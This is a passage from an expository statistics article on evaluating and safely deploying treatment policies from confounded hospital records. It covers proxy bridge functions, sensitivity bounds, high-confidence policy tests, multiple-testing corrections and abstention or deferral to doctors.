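A *bridge function* h gives each blood-sample result a score, chosen so that the average score in every hidden group equals that group's recovery rate with treatment. We can't see the groups, but under the proxy assumptions the scores must also match the recovery rates in the table:

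0.7 · h(normal) + 0.3 · h(abnormal) = 0.76

0.5 · h(normal) + 0.5 · h(abnormal) = 0.60

The solution is h(normal) = 1.0 and h(abnormal) = 0.2. Half of the 1,000 patients have a normal sample, so the average score is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. This is the correct value of 60%, calculated without knowing who was frail.

For a series of decisions, earlier observations can serve as Z and later ones as W. The analyst then needs a bridge function for each step to carry the value of later steps back to earlier ones.

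The method becomes unreliable when proxies are weak. Suppose each reading is normal for 55% of robust patients and 45% of frail ones. The share of treated patients with a normal blood sample would then differ by only 0.75 percentage points between those with normal and abnormal temperatures, compared with 20 points for the stronger proxies. To find h, we have to divide by this difference. With 500 treated patients, its standard error is about 4.5 points, so even its sign would be uncertain and the estimated value could be almost anything.

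If temperature carries no information about frailty, the two equations become identical and even unlimited data cannot determine h. The same problem can arise when there are more hidden groups than proxy readings. An assumption called *completeness* rules out such cases. Bruns-Smith and Zhou point out that it cannot be verified, and that estimating a bridge function is an *ill-posed inverse problem*, in which small errors in the data can cause large errors in the estimate.

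When proxies are informative but weak, a wide interval reflects a lack of data, although the hospital might need an unrealistic number of records to narrow it. When the proxies are uninformative, the hospital is missing a variable and should look for a better measurement. If a supposed proxy affects recovery directly, the method can produce a narrow interval around the wrong value.

### When past actions determine what the log contains

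Even without confounding, a log can contain very little information about a new policy. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, proves that when the behaviour policy depends on history, the number of records needed to evaluate such a policy can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

The proof uses a grid with two lanes that look identical. At each step, an agent can continue in its lane or go through a gate that puts it in a particular lane. At the end, it receives a reward with probability 25% in one lane and 75% in the other. The only unknown is which lane the agent enters if its first action is to continue. The candidate policy always continues, so its value is either 25% or 75%.

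The behaviour policy chooses its actions partly according to the last gate it used. Once a logged run goes through a gate, the rest of the run contains no information about the unknown lane. Only runs that never use a gate are informative, and with H steps their share is:

(1/3) · (2/3)^(H − 2)

The best possible estimator needs 43 runs to identify the candidate policy's value with 90% probability when there are 4 steps, and 143,982 runs when there are 24. Only about six of those runs are informative in either case. If the analyst could run the candidate policy, seven runs would be enough for any number of steps.

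Jajoo's theorem applies to a fixed log and a behaviour policy that uses no hidden information. It holds even if the analyst knows both policies, knows that only two environments are possible, and has unlimited computing power. The log also looks good by several common measures: the behaviour policy gives every action a probability of at least one sixth, each hidden state is common, and what happens later in the log helps reveal the current state. That last property holds only on average over the histories that lead to a state, and the problem might be easier if it held after each history. The theorem also describes a worst case, so it does not show that typical medical problems are this hard.

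The interval in this example is wide because of a lack of data, since unlimited records would determine the value exactly. But the useful records are so rare that collecting more data of the same kind may never yield enough of them. A hospital should therefore check that each condition and each action is common, and also count how many patients followed the candidate policy's whole course of treatment.

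### Variables missing only at deployment

Sometimes the log contains everything that influenced the doctors, but the new policy cannot use all of it. A law might prohibit decisions based on socio-economic status, for example, or a laboratory result might arrive too late. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) study this situation, called *runtime confounding*, in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*.

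Here the log does determine the candidate's value, provided that doctors took each action often enough in every situation. The analyst uses only the information available at deployment to calculate the probability that the candidate takes an action, but uses the full log to calculate the probability that the doctors did:

Weight at each step = π(a | information at deployment) / e(a | full recorded history)

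Suppose the hospital's log did record which patients were frail, but the deployed policy cannot use frailty. Of the 375 robust patients whom doctors treated, 300 recovered, as did 50 of the 125 frail ones. The weights are 1/0.75 for robust patients and 1/0.25 for frail ones, so the estimate for treating everyone is 300/0.75 + 50/0.25 = 600 recoveries per 1,000 patients, or 60%, which is correct. If the analyst deleted frailty from the log because the policy can't use it, the estimate would return to the misleading 70%.

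In simulations with 8,000 patients and five decisions, Kim and colleagues found that deleting such variables led to worse policies as confounding became stronger. The resulting 95% confidence intervals also contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. Their method avoided most of these problems.

In this setting the log contains every confounder, so a wide interval reflects a lack of data. But some of the logged variables are missing at deployment, and even the best available policy may be worse than one that could use them. Kim and colleagues estimate this loss by splitting the log in two. They learn two policies on one half, one with the extra variables and one without, then compare the policies' values on the other half.

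The hospital can use the same comparison to decide whether to make a variable available, such as by paying for a faster laboratory test. Under the simpler rule, it acquires the variable if the estimated gain exceeds the variable's cost. Kim and colleagues also propose a stricter rule, which requires the lower confidence bound on the net gain to be above zero.

They tried the confidence check in a simulator of Alzheimer's disease with eight treatments, 20,000 patients and five decisions. The policy could not initially use a cognitive test score, the disease subtype or four biomarkers. Adding the subtype improved the policy's value by 6.05 on average (95% interval 5.58 to 6.53). Adding the other five variables made little or no difference.

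Even when the variables cost nothing, the check selected the subtype, which would have helped, in only 58.7% of 92 repetitions. It selected one of the useless biomarkers in 1.1% and kept the existing runtime policy in the remaining 40.2%. That policy was also learned, but without the extra variable, so a hospital cannot tell from this comparison whether either policy is better than its doctors.

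## Testing whether the whole policy may be deployed

At Γ = 1.5, the worst-case gain from treating everyone is +2.5 percentage points, but this is calculated as if the recovery rates among 1,000 patients were exact. Another 1,000 patients from the same wards would have slightly different rates, and the worst case might be negative. Before the hospital replaces its doctors' decisions, it needs a test that allows for chance as well as hidden confounding.

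### The rule and the order of steps

The hospital deploys the candidate policy only if:

Lower confidence bound on the worst-case gain > decision margin

The worst-case gain is the lower end of the identified interval at the chosen Γ. The confidence bound is computed from the sample and lies below the worst-case gain with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If Γ is large enough, the true gain is at least the worst-case gain. With a 95% bound, a policy whose true gain does not exceed the margin then has at most a 5% chance of passing.

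As with Γ, the hospital should fix the error rate and the margin before anyone sees the result. The steps, in order, are:

1. Fix Γ, the error rate and the decision margin.
2. Divide the records at random into a learning part and a test part.
3. Choose one candidate policy using only the learning part.
4. Compute its lower confidence bound on the test part, once.
5. Deploy the policy if the bound exceeds the margin, and otherwise keep current practice.

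*Sample splitting* divides the records into two parts, one for choosing a policy and one for testing it. A learner that compares many policies tends to pick one that did well partly by chance on the records used to choose it, so its results on those records overstate how good it is. The test records did not influence the choice, so they give a fair estimate.

The 5% limits the chance that a policy no better than current practice passes the test, not the share of adopted policies that are bad. If a hospital tests 100 candidates and none is better than current practice, up to five will pass on average, and all of those adoptions will be mistakes. A failed test doesn't show that a candidate is worse than the doctors, because there may be too few records or Γ may be too large.

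### The test in the running example

Suppose the hospital chose "treat everyone" using other records, so that all 1,000 patients can serve as the test part. Let p₁ be the recovery rate among treated patients and p₀ the rate among untreated patients. Each group contains half the patients, and in the worst case each treated patient who did not recover represents Γ untreated patients. The worst-case gain is therefore:

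Worst-case gain = ½ · [1 − Γ(1 − p₁) − p₀]

If we treat the group sizes n₁ and n₀ as fixed, its standard error is:

SE = ½ · √[ Γ² · p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ]

The one-sided 95% lower bound is the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors. With Γ = 1, the standard error is 1.5 points, and the bound is 10 − 2.5 = +7.5 points. With Γ = 1.5, an error in p₁ changes the estimate more because treated patients may represent more untreated ones. The standard error rises to 1.9 points, and the bound is 2.5 − 3.1 = −0.6 points.

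| Γ | Estimated worst-case gain | Lower bound, 1,000 patients | Lower bound, 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 points | +7.5 | +9.2 |
| 1.5 | +2.5 points | −0.6 | +1.5 |
| 2 | −5 points | −8.8 | −6.2 |

With a margin of zero, the policy passes at Γ = 1 with either sample, but at Γ = 1.5 only with the larger one. At Γ = 2 it fails at any sample size, because more records bring the bound closer to −5 points but never above it.

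The result at Γ = 1.5 also depends on which patients happen to be sampled. If the true recovery rates are 70% and 50%, the policy has a 37% chance of passing a test on 1,000 patients and a 99% chance of passing one on 10,000. The confidence bound reaches zero at Γ = 1.46 with 1,000 patients and at Γ = 1.60 with 10,000. Both values are below the breakdown value of 1.67, which ignores sampling error.

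These formulas work because all the charts in the example are alike. When charts differ, the hospital can use the estimator in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, whose low variance helps keep the confidence bound close to the estimate. The hospital can also use the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the records at random, with replacement, and recomputes the worst case each time. *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023) traces the bootstrap's use with the marginal sensitivity model to a 2019 method.

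### What the decision margin pays for

A margin of zero means any demonstrable improvement justifies a change. But changing practice has costs, such as new software and staff training. If the hospital judges that it would take at least ten more recoveries per 1,000 patients to justify these costs, the margin should be at least 1 percentage point.

Drift is another reason for a margin, because the test measures the gain for the kinds of patients in the records and future patients may differ. If up to 2% of future patients are of a kind not in the records, in the worst case all of them would have recovered under current practice and none would under the new policy. This would lower the overall gain by about 2 points.

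*InvEvolve* (2026), which uses language models to write rules for managing inventory, similarly replaces its best rule so far only when a new one improves on it by at least a fixed amount, ε. It tests rules by replaying past data, and its guarantee allows for differences between those data and conditions after deployment.

A margin can also cover biases that Γ leaves out, such as recoveries that staff recorded wrongly, but it should not allow for hidden confounding a second time. In the example, the worst-case gain falls by 1.5 points for every 0.1 added to Γ. Setting Γ = 1.5 and then adding a 2-point margin for confounding is therefore equivalent to setting Γ = 1.63, apart from sampling error. If a hospital believes that confounding could be that strong, it should say so and raise Γ. The margin should not cover sampling error either, because the confidence bound already allows for it.

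Double counting greatly increases the number of patients the policy needs to pass. At Γ = 1.5 and with the same recovery rates, the policy needs about 1,600 patients with no margin, 4,300 with a margin of 1 point and 39,000 with a margin of 2 points. With a margin of 2.5 points or more, it cannot pass with any number of patients.

Sometimes nobody can put a limit on the remaining bias. Shekhar and Howard (2026), in *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence*, studied a rule for setting minimum prices in online advertising auctions. On logged auctions, the rule raised revenue by 47.7%, with a lower confidence bound of 45.8%. Five simpler decision procedures would all have led to a launch. Shekhar and Howard instead recommended a live trial, because the logs did not show how bidders would react to higher prices or how auctions affect one another through shared advertising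 budgets. The bound was calculated with bidders' behaviour held fixed, so even a much higher one would not have resolved these questions.

### High-confidence policy improvement

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an influential version of this test for series of decisions. The user chooses a minimum acceptable performance and an error rate δ. The algorithm returns either a new policy or "No Solution Found", and the chance that it returns a policy that performs below the minimum is at most δ. If the minimum is the current policy's performance, "No Solution Found" means keeping that policy.

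The algorithm learns a candidate policy from one fifth of the records and tests it on the other four fifths. It searches for the policy with the highest estimated performance among those predicted to pass the test. With few records, a policy can look excellent on the learning records and then fail the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore also offer a version that limits how far the candidate can move from the current policy. They set the limit by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back some of the learning records to check the result.

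For each record i in the test part, the algorithm multiplies the outcome (on a scale from 0 to 1) by the record's inverse propensity weight to get a weighted outcome Xᵢ. It then computes a lower bound on the average of Xᵢ in one of three ways.

The first is a concentration inequality, which is valid for any sample size. It caps each weighted outcome at a number c. With m records, the bound is:

Average of min(Xᵢ, c) − √(2s² · ln(2/δ)/m) − 7c · ln(2/δ)/(3(m − 1))

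Here s² is the sample variance of the capped values. Capping can only lower the average, so the bound remains valid. A cap is necessary because the last term grows with c. With 1,000 records and δ = 5%, the term subtracts 0.017 if c is 2, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ten-day treatment policy has weights of 1,024, and if c were that high, the term would subtract 8.8. The algorithm therefore uses a twentieth of the test records to choose a good cap and the rest to compute the bound.

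The second method is Student's *t*-test, which assumes that the average follows a normal distribution, a good approximation in large samples. The third is a bootstrap that corrects for skewed data and uses 2,000 resamples. These two methods usually give higher bounds, but their error rates can exceed δ, so Thomas and colleagues call them "semi-safe".

They compared the concentration inequality, the *t*-test and the bootstrap on artificial data with a long upper tail, which weighted outcomes often have. In 100,000 trials at each sample size, the concentration inequality never made an error, so it was far more cautious than the permitted 5% error rate required. The *t*-test was too cautious on small samples, but its error rate approached 5% as the sample grew. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% from 20 records to 2,000.

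Their three experiments used a small grid maze, Mountain Car (a standard control problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill), and a simulation of targeted advertising built from a large company's data. In Mountain Car, the concentration inequality never supported a change with 50 recorded runs, but it did with 900, or with 400 when combined with cross-validation. With 5,000 runs, all three methods found an optimal policy. In a version of the algorithm that collects new data as it goes, the bootstrap could support improvements after as few as 50 runs. The algorithm made no errors in the maze or advertising experiments, and its error rate in Mountain Car was below 0.6%.

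These experiments had no hidden confounding, because a computer made the logged decisions with known probabilities. A hospital would have to estimate its doctors' propensities from the charts, and the confidence bound would then account for chance but not for anything missing from the charts. In the earlier example with robust and frail patients, treating everyone has a true gain of zero but an apparent gain of 10 points in the log. A test that assumes Γ = 1 gives a lower bound of +7.5 points with 1,000 patients and +9.2 with 10,000, so more data would make the hospital more confident in the wrong answer.

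### Testing several candidates

With one candidate, the test has a 5% error rate. If the hospital tests two useless policies on the same records and deploys whichever passes, its chance of a mistake can be as high as 10%. With 20 unrelated candidates, that chance can reach 64%.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. With five candidates, each gets 1%, and the hospital subtracts 2.33 standard errors instead of 1.645. In the example with Γ = 1.5 and 10,000 patients, this lowers the bound from +1.5 to +1.1 points. With 2,949 candidates, the bound would be almost zero.

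The correction is stricter than necessary when candidates are similar. *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) studies policies that treat everyone whose score is above a cutoff. Policies with nearby cutoffs make the same decision for most people, so their estimates tend to be too high or too low together. The method simulates these correlated errors to find how many standard errors to subtract from each estimate so that all the lower bounds hold at once with the chosen probability. It then deploys the policy with the highest estimated gain among those that pass.

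Testing several cutoffs also protects against an unlucky choice in the learning part, which contains only a fifth of the data. At a 5% error rate, Cho and colleagues' methods found an acceptable change more than twice as often as the *t*-test version of high-confidence policy improvement on two synthetic datasets, and about 50% more often on data from a French trial of job-search counselling. Their single-cutoff version did this too, so much of the advantage came from lower-variance estimates. Their methods also estimate the gain over the baseline directly, whereas high-confidence policy improvement treats the baseline's performance as known.

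In our example, at Γ = 1, testing the candidate's value against a fixed 60% gives a lower bound of +6.6 points on the gain, while testing the gain itself gives +7.5. The second bound is higher because the recoveries among treated patients count towards both policies, so part of the sampling error cancels in the difference.

*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses simultaneous bounds to decide how many answers a language model should draw before returning the one with the highest score. The default is to draw a single answer. The method chooses the number whose gain over the default has the largest lower bound, and keeps the default if no bound is positive. Its guarantee against harm holds only as the sample grows large.

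### Learning and testing on the same records

Sample splitting wastes data because it uses each part only for learning or only for testing. When the differences between policies are small compared with the noise, a policy that looks good in one part often fails in the other.

*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses all the records both to shortlist candidates and to test them. The method computes a lower bound for each candidate, adds random noise to it, and shortlists candidates whose noisy bound exceeds a noisy threshold. Because of the noise, changing any one person's record has little effect on the probability of any particular shortlist. This property is called *algorithmic stability* and comes from research on privacy. It limits how closely the shortlist can fit the quirks of the data, so the same records can still provide a valid test. The final test uses a stricter error rate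 to account for the reuse, but it has to correct only for the candidates on the shortlist.

Cho and colleagues tried the method on a text-message experiment at a technology company. They searched 2,949 candidate policies for one that kept more users without raising the cost of messages by more than half. With about 12,000 observations and bounds valid for any sample size, the method found an acceptable policy in 99.3% of repetitions, compared with at most 34% for sample splitting or the Bonferroni correction. It never returned a policy that broke the requirements.

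The advantage depends on the data. In a synthetic test with 2,500 candidates, the method found an acceptable policy in 20% of repetitions, compared with 54% for the Bonferroni correction and 51% for sample splitting with a quarter of the data used for learning. The noise that makes reuse possible can hide good candidates. The method also requires known propensities, which are available from an experiment but not from a hospital's records.

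### Risk control with an identified interval

*Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability* (Ek and Zachariah, 2025) combines sample splitting with the marginal sensitivity model. The method controls *treatment risk*, the share of treated patients who do not benefit, because these patients bear the side effects without any benefit. The user sets a maximum risk, a confidence level and Γ.

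The method uses one part of the records to learn a series of policies, from strict ones that treat few patients to more permissive ones. For each policy, it uses the other part to compute an upper confidence bound on the worst-case treatment risk. It considers a policy only if its bound and those of all the stricter policies are below the maximum allowed risk. Among these policies, it chooses the one with the lowest worst-case estimate of poor outcomes in the whole population. Testing in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure is a common way to avoid a Bonferroni correction. The guarantee requires that the policy learned with the maximum risk as its target reaches that maximum.

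In a simulation with hidden confounding of strength 2, Ek and Zachariah learned policies from 1,000 different datasets of 2,000 patients each. When they assumed Γ = 1, the method failed to keep the risk below the maximum with the specified 90% probability. When they assumed Γ = 2, it succeeded, but more patients in the population failed to recover because the method withheld treatment more often.

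A policy can satisfy a limit on treatment risk and still do worse than current practice. In the running example, a hospital that set the maximum risk at 45% could treat everyone even if only 55% recovered, although 60% recover under current practice. A hospital that wants to limit risk and improve on current practice has to test the gain as well.

### How the test fails in practice

**Repeated testing.** If a candidate fails, the hospital may adjust it and try again on the same test records. Those records then influence the next candidate, so they no longer provide an independent check. *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (Radi, Hanna and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by using a new batch of data for each test. Even with new data, the chance of wrongly passing a policy grows with the number of tests. If each test allows a 5% chance of this error, a policy that is no better than current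 practice can have a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. The hospital could plan for ten tests and allow 0.5% for each, which keeps the total chance within 5%.

Thomas and colleagues are less strict. Their guarantee applies to each round separately, and in practice they recommend reusing old test data, even though those data influence later candidates. They expect the concentration inequality to be conservative enough to outweigh the resulting bias, and their low error rates support this for the problems they tried.

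Another solution is a test that remains valid however often the hospital looks at the results. *The Certification Exponent* (Wang, 2026) describes such a test as a series of bets. The analyst starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each new record that the candidate is better. The analyst sets the odds so that, if the candidate is no better, the bets cannot make money on average and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The hospital can therefore deploy the policy as soon as the total reaches 20. Wang assumes that the probabilities behind the logged decisions are known exactly, so this test does not allow for hidden confounding either.

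**Bounds valid only in large samples.** The figures in our table use a normal approximation, which is reasonable with 500 patients in each group but can fail badly with fewer. Suppose doctors treated three patients of a rare type and all three recovered. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero and therefore a lower bound of 100% on the recovery rate. But if the true rate were 37%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing three recoveries, so the correct 95% lower bound is 37%.

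In the text-message study, Cho and colleagues tested large-sample bounds on 500 observations or fewer. When sample splitting left only a quarter of the data for the test, up to 44% of the policies it returned broke a requirement, although the error rate was supposed to be 10%. (The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 10% also counts repetitions in which the method kept the baseline.)

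Bounds that are valid for any sample size avoid this problem but make the test harder to pass. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple bound of this kind, gives a lower bound in our example at Γ = 1.5 of −2.4 points with 1,000 patients and +0.9 points with 10,000. The policy still passes with 10,000 patients, so that result does not depend on the normal approximation.

**Extreme weights.** When a few records have most of the weight, as can happen over a long series of decisions, the confidence bound may be too low to show a real improvement. Radi and colleagues saw this in Mountain Car, where two of their learning methods produced better policies than the one that generated the data. Bounds based on weighting alone never detected the improvement, but bounds that used a model of how the car moves did, whether or not they also used weighting. An error in such a model can bias the estimate, however,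 and the confidence bound may not allow for that bias.

**Poor overlap.** The candidate policy may choose a treatment that doctors never gave to similar patients. Wang proves that a valid test can then pass the policy only if the policy would still beat current practice when every such choice leads to the worst possible outcome. Suppose doctors never treated a tenth of patients, and half of that group recovered. A policy that treats everyone could lose all of those recoveries, lowering the overall recovery rate by 5 percentage points. To pass, it would have to produce a larger gain among the other patients. The hospital could instead propose a policy that leaves the untreated group to the doctors, which would remove this possible loss.

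## Changing decisions only where the evidence is strong

At Γ = 2, the policy of treating everyone fails the confidence test however many records the hospital has, because its worst-case gain is −5 points. The charts also record age, which we have ignored so far, and the evidence may be much stronger for some age groups than for others. The hospital could change the decision only for patients in the groups with strong evidence and abstain for the rest, leaving those decisions to their doctors.

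Suppose half of the 1,000 patients are young and half are old, and doctors treated half of each group.

| Group | Recovery rate with treatment | Recovery rate without treatment | Current practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80% | 45% | 62.5% |
| Old | 60% | 55% | 57.5% |
| All | 70% | 50% | 60% |

At Γ = 2, each treated patient can represent between half an untreated patient and two untreated patients of the same age. Among the young, 20% of treated patients did not recover. In the worst case, each of them represents two untreated patients, so 40% of the untreated young would not have recovered with treatment and 60% would. Treating all the young then has a value of (80% + 60%)/2 = 70%, 7.5 points above current practice.

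Among the old, 40% of treated patients did not recover. They cannot all represent two untreated patients, because the 60% who recovered must represent at least half a patient each. So at least 30% of the untreated old would have recovered with treatment. The worst-case value of treating all the old is therefore (60% + 30%)/2 = 45%, which is 12.5 points below current practice. Withholding treatment from all of them is no safer, since the same method gives a worst case 16.25 points below current practice.

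If the hospital treats all the young patients and lets doctors keep deciding for the old ones, the gain is at least 7.5 points for the young half and zero for the old half, or at least 3.75 points overall.

| Γ within each group | Treating all the young: gain among the young | Treating all the old: gain among the old | Treat everyone: overall gain | Treat the young, abstain for the old: overall gain |
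|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +17.5 | +2.5 | +10 | +8.75 |
| 1.5 | +12.5 | −7.5 | +2.5 | +6.25 |
| 2 | +7.5 | −12.5 | −2.5 | +3.75 |

Partial abstention can help even if the whole policy has a positive worst-case gain. At Γ = 1.5, treating everyone has a worst-case gain of 2.5 points, but that average includes a possible loss of 7.5 points among the old. Treating only the young and leaving the old to their doctors raises the worst-case gain to 6.25 points and the breakdown value from 1.73 to 2.75.

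The partial policy also passes when we account for sampling error. At Γ = 2, the worst-case gain among the 500 young patients has a standard error of 3.0 points, so its 95% lower bound is +2.6 points, or +1.3 points overall.

### Γ within groups and Γ for the pooled data

At Γ = 2, the worst-case gain from treating everyone was −5 points when we ignored age, but it is −2.5 now that we account for it. The pooled calculation gives old patients too much weight. In its worst case, the 250 treated old patients represent at least 275 untreated old patients, although there are only 250.

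Γ also has a different meaning in the pooled data. Jin and colleagues define it for patients with the same chart. If the chart includes age, Γ limits how far hidden factors can move a patient's odds of treatment from the average for that age. In the pooled data, Γ limits how far they can move those odds from the average for all patients, so age counts as a hidden factor.

This makes no difference to the individual limits in our example, because doctors treated half of each group. But if they had treated 80% of the young and 20% of the old, the odds of treatment would be 4 and 1/4, compared with 1 in the pooled data. The pooled Γ would then have to be at least 4 even if doctors had considered only age, while Γ = 1 would be correct within each group. A hospital that adds a variable to the analysis therefore has to choose Γ again.

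### Policy learning with abstention

With dozens of variables in the chart, a learner has to find the cases where it should abstain. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, present a method for this. It assumes no hidden confounding, so Γ = 1 throughout. The learned policy has three possible outputs: treat, do not treat, or abstain. The method works as follows:

1. Divide the records into two halves.
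2. On the first half, find the policy with the highest estimated value among those that always make a decision.
3. Also keep every policy whose estimated value is close to the highest. The permitted gap is larger for policies that disagree with the best one about more patients, because chance can then create a larger difference.
4. Turn each of these near-optimal policies into one that abstains wherever it disagrees with the best one.
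5. On the second half, choose the abstaining policy with the highest score, which includes a bonus for abstaining.

In the two-group example, "treat everyone" has the highest estimated value, 70%, followed by "treat only the young" at 67.5%. With 500 patients in the first half, the standard error of this 2.5-point difference is about 3.1 points, so both policies could be near-optimal. They disagree only about the old, so the combined policy treats the young and abstains for the old. "Treat only the old" is 17.5 points worse than "treat everyone", about six standard errors, so it is unlikely to be in the near-optimal set.

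In the final step, the score for abstaining is the average of the patient's two potential outcomes plus a bonus p:

[Y(1) + Y(0)]/2 + p

Abstaining scores the value of choosing by coin flip, plus p. For an old patient, abstaining scores 57.5% + p and treating scores 60%, so abstaining is better if p is more than 2.5 points. The better action beats a coin flip by half the size of the treatment effect, so abstaining scores higher whenever the effect is smaller than 2p in either direction.

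The bonus allows a faster learning rate. *Regret* here is the value of the best policy in the set that always decides, V(π\*), minus the score of the learned policy. With probability at least 1 − δ:

Regret ≤ C · [d · log(n/d) + log(1/δ)] / (p · n · κ²)

C is a constant, d measures how flexible the set of policies is, n is the number of records and κ is the smallest probability of either action. Ignoring the logarithm, a hundred times as many records make this limit a hundred times smaller. Without a bonus, the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the same increase makes it ten times smaller.

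The faster rate applies to a score that includes the bonus, so it matters only if abstaining is worth that much more than a coin flip. This is doubtful in the two-group example because the method assumes no hidden confounding. Under that assumption, the doctors' choices among old patients were no better than random, and their 57.5% recovery rate is exactly what a coin flip would achieve. A positive bonus then needs another justification, such as better information that doctors will have in future or the burden of changing practice.

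Another justification, from Sawarni and colleagues, is that outcomes may change after the hospital collects the records. They give the example of a vaccine whose latest version differs from the one in the data. Suppose such changes could lower the two average outcomes by a combined α. Choosing one action exposes a patient to a loss of up to α, while choosing by coin flip limits the expected loss to α/2. Maximising the worst-case value is then equivalent to using a bonus of α/2.

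### The effect margin and the bonus

Earlier results achieved the fast rate by assuming an *effect margin*, a minimum distance h between the treatment effect and zero in every kind of case:

|τ(x)| ≥ h for every chart x

Here τ(x) is the average effect of treatment for patients with chart x. If Γ = 1, the effects in our example are 35 points for the young and 5 points for the old, so an effect margin of 5 points holds. The assumption makes learning easier because it rules out effects close to zero, whose signs take many records to determine. Unlike the decision margin, which the hospital chooses, the effect margin is a claim about patients, and it fails if there is even one kind of patient for whom treatment makes no difference.

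The bonus rewards the learner for abstaining when the effect is small, so the learner has to choose an action only where the effect is larger. This creates a synthetic effect margin even though the effects themselves can be arbitrarily close to zero.

If a real effect margin holds, Sawarni and colleagues can remove the abstentions. They set p = h/2, learn an abstaining policy on two thirds of the records, and use the last third to choose an action wherever that policy abstained. This achieves the fast rate without the usual assumption that the set of policies contains the best possible rule. The method requires either that policies in the set differ on only a limited number of kinds of patient, or that the analyst can estimate treatment effects well.

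An effect margin does not resolve hidden confounding. At Γ = 2, the treatment effect among the old could be anywhere from −21 to +29 points. Even if we know the effect is at least 5 points from zero, we cannot tell whether treatment helps or harms them.

### Testing the partial policy

For safe policy improvement, Sawarni and colleagues combine the abstaining learner with a confidence test. They choose several bonuses, from small to large, and learn one policy for each on the training records. Policies learned with larger bonuses abstain more. Wherever a policy abstains, they substitute the baseline's action. They then use separate records to test each policy's gain over the baseline, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of bonuses. They return the first policy whose lower confidence bound on this gain is above zero.

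Sawarni and colleagues compared this algorithm with two versions of high-confidence policy improvement and with a simpler method they call safe empirical welfare maximisation. The simpler method learns the policy with the highest estimated value, without abstention, and then applies the same kind of test to that policy. They used synthetic data with 200 to 5,000 records and varied the amount of noise and the gap between the baseline and the best policy. They report 100 repetitions per setting in the main text but 500 in an appendix.

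With 500 records or fewer, simple welfare maximisation did best. With 1,000 or more, the abstaining algorithm found improvements most often and had the largest average gain among the policies it accepted. Its error rate stayed within the permitted 5%. The algorithm probably did worse in small samples partly because it divides its training records in half again. It also tested five bonuses, so each test was allowed an error rate of only 1%. A hospital with a few hundred records may therefore do better by testing a single simple policy.

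In these simulations, the treatment effect ranged from −2 to 2 and was within 0.1 of zero for about a tenth of cases. The algorithm's advantage therefore did not depend on a large effect margin. But the propensities were known and there was no hidden confounding, so the simulations did not test how it would perform on confounded hospital records.

### Where a confounding bound would go

The method abstains in response to sampling error. Enough records would make it clear that old patients recovered 5 points more often with treatment than without. The learner would then treat them too if the bonus were below 2.5 points, although at Γ = 2 this could lower their recovery rate by 12.5 points.

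To protect against this, the hospital would have to replace the estimated gain in the final test, V̂(π̂) − V̂(ω), where π̂ is the learned policy and ω is the baseline. Sawarni and colleagues estimate both values with inverse propensity weighting or a related method that assumes no hidden confounding. If abstaining returns the case to the doctors, the replacement is:

Worst-case gain = E[ 1{π̃(X) ≠ abstain} · (μ⁻(X, π̃(X)) − Y) ]

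Here π̃ is the policy with its abstentions, the indicator 1{...} is one where the policy decides and zero where it abstains, and μ⁻ is the lowest average outcome consistent with the records and Γ. For young patients, μ⁻ is 70% and the average logged outcome is 62.5%. They are half the patients, so the formula gives the same 3.75 points as before. Old patients contribute zero because their doctors still decide. This would not be true if a fitted copy of the doctors decided instead, because the copy is a different policy.

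The hospital would then compute a lower confidence bound on this quantity. The learning stage can still use the ordinary estimates, since a poor candidate should fail the test, but it may then produce candidates that abstain in the wrong places. Using worst-case values in learning too would give better candidates, but the fast regret rate would need a new proof.

Other methods also use a confounding bound to decide when to abstain. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) recommends an action only if the interval for the treatment effect excludes zero, and otherwise defers to an expert. In a test with simulated outcomes and one hidden variable, the error rate fell as the method deferred more cases. *B-Learner* (2023) uses the same rule. At Γ = 2, the effect is between +11 and +51 points for the young, so this rule would recommend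 treating them and would defer to an expert for the old.

However, a positive average effect does not prove that treating everyone beats doctors who can tell which patients the treatment would harm. Ghoummaid and Shalit, in *When to Act and When to Ask*, therefore also consider how well the expert did. They assign each option a cost and learn to choose the cheapest:

Cost of choosing an action = highest possible average outcome under the other action − lowest possible average outcome under this one

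Cost of deferring = lowest possible average outcome under the action the expert rejected − logged outcome

For the young at Γ = 2, treating has a loss of −11.3 points and deferring has a loss of −10.6 on average, so the rule narrowly favors treatment. At Γ = 2.1 it would defer, although treating all the young would still gain at least 6.5 points over their doctors' decisions. An optimistic version of this conservative rule uses the highest possible outcome instead of the lowest to calculate the loss from deferring, so it defers less often.

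Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding* that individual logged outcomes make these costs noisy. Their method is more likely to defer when there is more overlap between the ranges of possible average outcomes under the two actions. At Γ = 2, the ranges for the young are 70–85% with treatment and 34–59% without, so they do not overlap. For the old, the ranges are 45–70% and 41–66%, so they mostly overlap.

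### Keeping the baseline where data are scarce

When there are many possible states and actions, a learner can also decide where to abstain by counting records. Ordinary learning algorithms may choose an action because it happened to work the one or two times it appears in the data. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, prevent this by copying the baseline's probability for any action that appears fewer than a set number of times in a given state. (This has nothing to do with the statistical bootstrap.)

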